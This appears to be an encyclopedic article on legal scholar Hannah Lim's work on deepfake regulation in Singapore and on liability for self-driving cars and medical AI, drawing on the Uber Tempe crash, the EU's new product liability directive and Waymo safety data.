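In an article in *The Straits Times* on 18 October 2023, Lim asked whether Singapore was ready for deepfakes, AI-generated media that convincingly imitate real people. She was most concerned about sexual deepfakes, which can be made from only one or two photos of the victim, easily found on social media. She cited an estimate by the detection firm Sensity AI that 90 to 95 per cent of deepfake videos since 2018 were non-consensual pornography. Her examples included Noelle Martin, an Australian who at 18 found her face in fake pornography cruder than deepfakes. The police told her they could do little. Lim also warned about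 lip-synching, which makes people appear to say things they never said and could be used to smear politicians before an election.

She thought banning the tools was impractical and looked at what victims could do. Copyright law might help someone who owned the original photo, but it would not correct the falsehood or repair a reputation. The PDPA covers false personal data, but its exception for publicly available material could defeat a claim once a fake was circulating online. Victims could go to court under harassment law, but it might not cover fakes that caused only discomfort or insult, and they might struggle to prove that an image was fake. Singapore's two recent online safety statutes regulated services and criminal content but gave individuals no way to seek redress.

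Lim recommended legislation like Australia's, which expressly covers doctored intimate images and provides for removal orders and fines. Singapore already had part of this, since its Penal Code has made it a crime since January 2020 to distribute intimate images, including altered ones, without consent. Her article does not discuss this offence. Her claim that victims lacked a quick way to get images removed was better supported.

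She also suggested that the law could require people to label deepfakes when uploading them, and pointed to China's rule that AI-generated content must carry a watermark. Labels could help against political fakes, where the harm depends on viewers believing them. They would do little for victims of fake sexual images, which can humiliate them even if everyone knows the images are fake. People who intend harm are also unlikely to comply. Lim mentioned that China also bans synthetic content that harms the "national image", but she did not discuss the risk to satire and political criticism.

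Singapore's Parliament passed the Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act on 5 November 2025. An Online Safety Commission opened on 29 June 2026, the day the first new rights to sue took effect (Ministry of Law, *Online Safety Commission and Online Safety (Relief and Accountability) Act 2025*, 2026). The Act fills several of the gaps Lim described.

| Problem Lim raised in 2023 | What the new Act provides |
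|---|---|
| Online safety law gave individuals no redress | Victims can report to the Commission, and can sue the person who posted the material, the administrator of the group or page, and the platform |
| Court action is slow, costly and intimidating | The Commissioner can order removal or restrict an account without a lawsuit |
| Victims often do not know who the perpetrator is | The Commissioner can obtain identity information from platforms, and victims can apply for it in order to sue |
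| Deepfakes need not carry a label | The ministry's account of the new duties includes no labelling requirement |

Victims must usually complain to the platform first and can go to the Commission if the platform does not respond adequately within 24 hours. They can go straight to the Commission for intimate image abuse, image-based child abuse and doxxing (publishing someone's personal details to harm them), according to Rajah & Tann Asia, a network of law firms. The first phase covers those three harms, along with online harassment and stalking. The government will gradually bring in the Act's other eight harms, including "inauthentic material abuse", the category that best fits a lip-synched fake with no sexual content. The first phase therefore does more for victims of sexual deepfakes than for people whose words have been faked.

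The Act is also relevant to Lim's 2015 preference for data protection law over a new tort. Parliament created new torts and a new regulator to deal with doxxing and intimate images, rather than relying on the PDPA.

According to her CV, Lim advised the Ministry of Law during its consultation on online safety. The Act resembles her article, but that does not show that she shaped it. In September 2023, K. Shanmugam, then the law minister, had already called for further laws to protect victims, and her article quotes his reasons.

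## Liability for self-driving cars and medical AI

Lim's work on personal data interprets a statute, but her book *Autonomous Vehicles and the Law* relies mainly on negligence because there was much less legislation in 2018 on vehicles whose software does some or all of the driving. The book's two reviewers, Veronika Žolnerčíková (2019) and Daniel Seng (2019), both give its length as 147 pages, although Lim's CV gives 200. Both reviews have the same title as the book.

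Engineers grade driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2 the software steers and brakes, but a human driver must supervise it constantly. The Teslas whose crashes Lim studied were at this level. At Level 4 the software drives without human supervision within set limits, such as a mapped area.

### The argument of the book

Lim begins by explaining how self-driving cars work. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings, and software uses the readings to steer and brake. According to Žolnerčíková, Lim's main criticism of the legal literature is that it treats the technology as brand new. Lim regards it as ordinary software with ordinary limits, and points out that conventional cars already have some of the same features.

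Lim next considers the standard of care, which a claimant in negligence has to prove the manufacturer fell below. Physical parts have what she calls "verifiable standards of care". An engineer can test, for example, whether a brake performs to its specification. She finds no equivalent for how driving software is developed or for the data it learns from. Suppose a manufacturer trains its software to recognise pedestrians using a million photographs, few of them taken at night. There is no accepted standard for how many night photographs are enough, so an injured pedestrian will struggle to prove that the manufacturer used too few.

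Under strict product liability, a producer is liable for harm from a defective product even if nobody proves carelessness. But the injured person must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, and both may depend on the same software. Lim concludes that regulators should intervene actively, for partly as well as fully automated vehicles. An official from one regulator, Singapore's Land Transport Authority, joined the panel at the launch of her book on autonomous vehicles, according to NTU's *Assoc Prof Hannah Lim launches new book on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019).

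The lack of a technical standard for software may not by itself make fault hard to prove. Goudkamp (2024), in *Automated Vehicle Liability and AI*, describes how courts raised the standard of care for human drivers once the law required vehicle owners to insure, until it came close to "liability regardless of fault". A court could similarly ask whether an autonomous vehicle drove as well as a careful person would have, without examining the code. However, a negligence claim against a manufacturer concerns the manufacturer's conduct, and even a carefully designed car may make a bad mistake. Making the manufacturer pay for every such mistake would in effect be strict liability.

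### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had designed the system to do all the driving on routes it had mapped, which corresponds to Level 4 automation, but a human operator sat behind the wheel to intervene. The NTSB, the US transport safety board, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

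| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar detects her, and the label changes to "other" |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | About 45 | The label switches several times between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | The label changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The label returns to "other", and the software plans to steer around her |
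| 1.2 | 43.2 | The label is "bicycle" again, now in the car's path; the software recognises an emergency but holds back the brakes |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | An alarm sounds, and the software begins a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the wheel |

Each time the software relabelled an object, it discarded the object's tracking history, so it could not detect that Herzberg was moving steadily across the road. It treated an object labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. Uber had not designed the system to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

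In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After that second, the car could no longer avoid Herzberg within the system's braking limit, and Uber had not programmed it to brake hard just to lessen an impact.

Lim's distinction between hardware and software fits these facts. The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, the system reported no sensor failure, and inspectors found no relevant mechanical defect. The failure was in the software, but investigators could describe it precisely because it lay largely in rules that engineers had chosen and because Uber gave them its data. Someone suing Uber would first have had to obtain that data, which would have been a bigger obstacle than the complexity of the software.

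Volvo had fitted the car with its own emergency braking, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. When Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, but a court could still ask why Uber tested a system on public roads without a safeguard at least as good as equipment already on sale.

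Lim could not have used most of this, because she relied on literature published before 26 May 2018 and the board did not release its detailed findings until November 2019. The news site Rappler noted that a preliminary report had already established that the software detected Herzberg nearly six seconds before impact. The later findings explained why it did not act. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber also told the board its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact. This suggests that the problem was solvable, but it does not prove that Uber was careless in March 2018, since companies learn from accidents.

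The NTSB's final report also put much of the blame on people, giving the operator's inattention as the probable cause. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip, and she looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The board also criticised Uber, which had cut the crew from two operators to one, had no safety division and rarely checked the video of its operators. A claimant could have relied on these failures without needing a standard for software, because courts are used to judging how companies supervise dangerous work. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within weeks, so their claim produced no judgment on the standard of care.

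### More sensors and more defendants

Seng objects that Lim's idea of reasonable care amounts to "more" of everything, including sensors, detailed maps and training data. Extra data brings noise, and the car has to reconcile conflicting readings. He imagines a case in which a second lidar detects a distant object it cannot classify, while the main lidar and the map show a clear road. The car could drive on, slow down, stop or ask a human for help, and each choice carries risks.

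Uber's one-second delay supports Seng, since Uber added it to deal with false alarms. But Lim could reply that in the Tempe crash, radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, whereas she became visible in the forward camera's recording only about two seconds before. A second kind of sensor can be worth the extra noise if the software combines the readings well.

Seng also thinks Lim concentrates too much on manufacturers and neglects the developers who integrate the sensors, maps and safety systems. The Tempe crash supports his criticism, because "the manufacturer" there could mean Volvo, which built the car; Velodyne, which made the lidar; or Uber, which developed the driving system and decided how it would brake.

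### Insurance and the new EU directive

Seng also wanted more on criminal liability and insurance. Both became important soon after the book came out. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber over Herzberg's death, and the car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

The UK Parliament passed the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act in July 2018, two months after Lim's cut-off date. Morgan, in *Tort and Autonomous Vehicle Accidents*, explains that the UK's existing compensation system depended on a negligent driver, and that a car driving itself has none. Under the Act, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The proof problem Lim identified remains, but an insurer with money and experts now has to deal with it instead of an injured pedestrian.

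Žolnerčíková criticises Lim's choice of legal sources. The technical chapters concentrate on the UK, the US and Australia, but the chapter on regulation covers US laws, the EU's product liability directive and Germany's Road Traffic Act. Lim does not explain the change. On EU product liability, she discusses guidelines from 2014 but omits a 2017 European Parliament report and an April 2018 European Commission document on liability for digital technologies. The omissions weaken her account of the limits of strict liability, because the EU was already considering how to change them.

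The EU has now replaced its 1985 directive. The new one, Directive 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and it deals directly with several of Lim's concerns:

- Software counts as a product, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. This also answers part of Seng's objection.
- Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.
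- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The court then presumes it, and the company can try to rebut the presumption.
- A court also presumes a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered.

The last rule strengthens Lim's case for regulation, because a safety requirement for driving software would also help victims prove their claims. The directive does not help people injured in Singapore, which has no general regime of strict product liability.

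### The German ethics guidelines

A commission set up by Germany's transport ministry published 20 ethical rules for automated driving in 2017. One forbids software from choosing between potential victims by personal features such as age or sex when a crash is unavoidable. Lim asks which of the rules anyone could enforce. According to Žolnerčíková, her answer depends on how much control the programmer really has, which varies with the type of programming.

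For example, engineers who write the car's decisions as explicit instructions can follow the rule on age by leaving age out, and an inspector can check that they did. A neural network contains no such instructions. It might respond to height or walking speed, which vary with age, and an inspector could discover this only by testing it on many scenes.

This approach is more practical than the usual debate about the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whom to sacrifice when someone must die. A rule putting human life first would have made no difference in Tempe, because Uber's software did not recognise that there was a person in the road.

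### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

Lim wrote in 2018 that neither statistics nor science proved that autonomous vehicles would be safer than existing traffic. This was reasonable at the time. Uber's test cars, for example, had 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, according to the NTSB, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. But those cars had operators ready to take over, so the figures are weak evidence of how the software would have driven alone.

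Her claim no longer holds for Waymo, which runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel. A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million driverless miles in four US cities. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, Waymo's cars had 85 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death and 92 per cent fewer crashes injuring pedestrians. The study was too small to compare deaths alone, since Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death. The results also do not carry over to other companies' cars, which use different sensors and software.

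When Tesla unveiled its robotaxi in October 2024, Lim called the two-seat design impractical. Her more serious objection was that the car lacked radar and lidar. Without them, she said, "I don't think it can sense the surroundings properly", and no algorithm could make up for that (Reuters' *Lot of sci-fi smoke and mirrors* (2024)). Other experts in the article also doubted Tesla's reliance on cameras, although one thought the video from its existing fleet might be an advantage.

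In June 2025, Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin, Texas, in existing Model Y cars that relied on cameras. The cars could evidently sense enough to complete ordinary trips, so Lim was wrong if she meant that they could not drive at all. She may have meant that they could not drive safely without supervision, which the early service did not settle because an employee rode in each car to intervene. A fair test would compare crash rates over many unsupervised miles, as Waymo has done. The Tempe recordings somewhat support her worry about darkness, although investigators found that people at the scene could see much better than the video suggested.

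### What the public wants

Lim is a co-investigator on ATTAIN\*SG, a Singapore project on public trust led by Shirley Ho. AI Singapore, which funds the project, lists no publications on its *ATTAIN\*SG* page, but Ho has published related work with Goh Tong Jee. *Explicating multiple dimensions of public’s and technology developers’ mental models of risks* (Ho and Goh, 2025) credits an AI Singapore grant and reports on seven focus groups of drivers, non-drivers and developers. The groups largely agreed about the benefits of autonomous transport services but differed over technological and social risks. Goh and Ho (2024) used six focus groups to study what makes policymakers, developers and the media trustworthy. Lim is not an author of either article.

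*Trustworthiness of AI for autonomous vehicles*, by Ho and Goh, summarizes research with 56 members of the public and nine experts. People wanted the AI to be reliable and explainable, and humans to keep some control when an accident was imminent. Drivers also liked the idea of automatic accident reports, which they thought would help settle liability. One developer warned that abrupt braking would reduce trust, even if the AI could do it easily. Uber faced a similar trade-off when it decided to delay emergency braking. Focus groups can identify such concerns but cannot measure how common they are.

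### Does the argument carry over to medicine?

In a hospital, a doctor usually decides how to use the software's output in treating a patient. In *AI-Assisted Decision-making in Healthcare* (2019), Lysaght, Lim and colleagues say a qualified professional should make the final decision. They compare the software to an X-ray machine, which doctors can use without understanding its engineering, as long as they know its performance and limitations. A court can then judge the doctor by established professional standards. The paper leaves open whether an algorithm could itself meet the standard of care.

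According to her CV, Lim spoke on "When things go wrong in AI-driven systems" at a workshop for UN trade law experts in Rome in May 2019 and later reviewed the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health.

For *Doctors’ perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems* (2024), Huang, Lim and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors at one Singapore hospital. The researchers described a fictional surgeon whose software, trained on the hospital's past patients, recommends an antibiotic for a tourist from South India. Fourteen doctors needed prompting from the interviewer to realise that the training data might not suit the tourist, and six never addressed the problem. Yet 22 of the 30 thought the surgeon should be liable if he followed the recommendation and the patient got worse. These answers are evidence of what doctors expect, but a court might disagree.

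Lim's concern about training data therefore applies to medicine too. Her argument about proof applies less directly, because the patient can sue the doctor, and courts know how to assess a doctor's conduct. This may be hard on the doctor, who could be liable for a flaw in data she has never seen. Holding her liable also assumes that she will notice the software's mistakes, as Uber assumed its operator would in Tempe.
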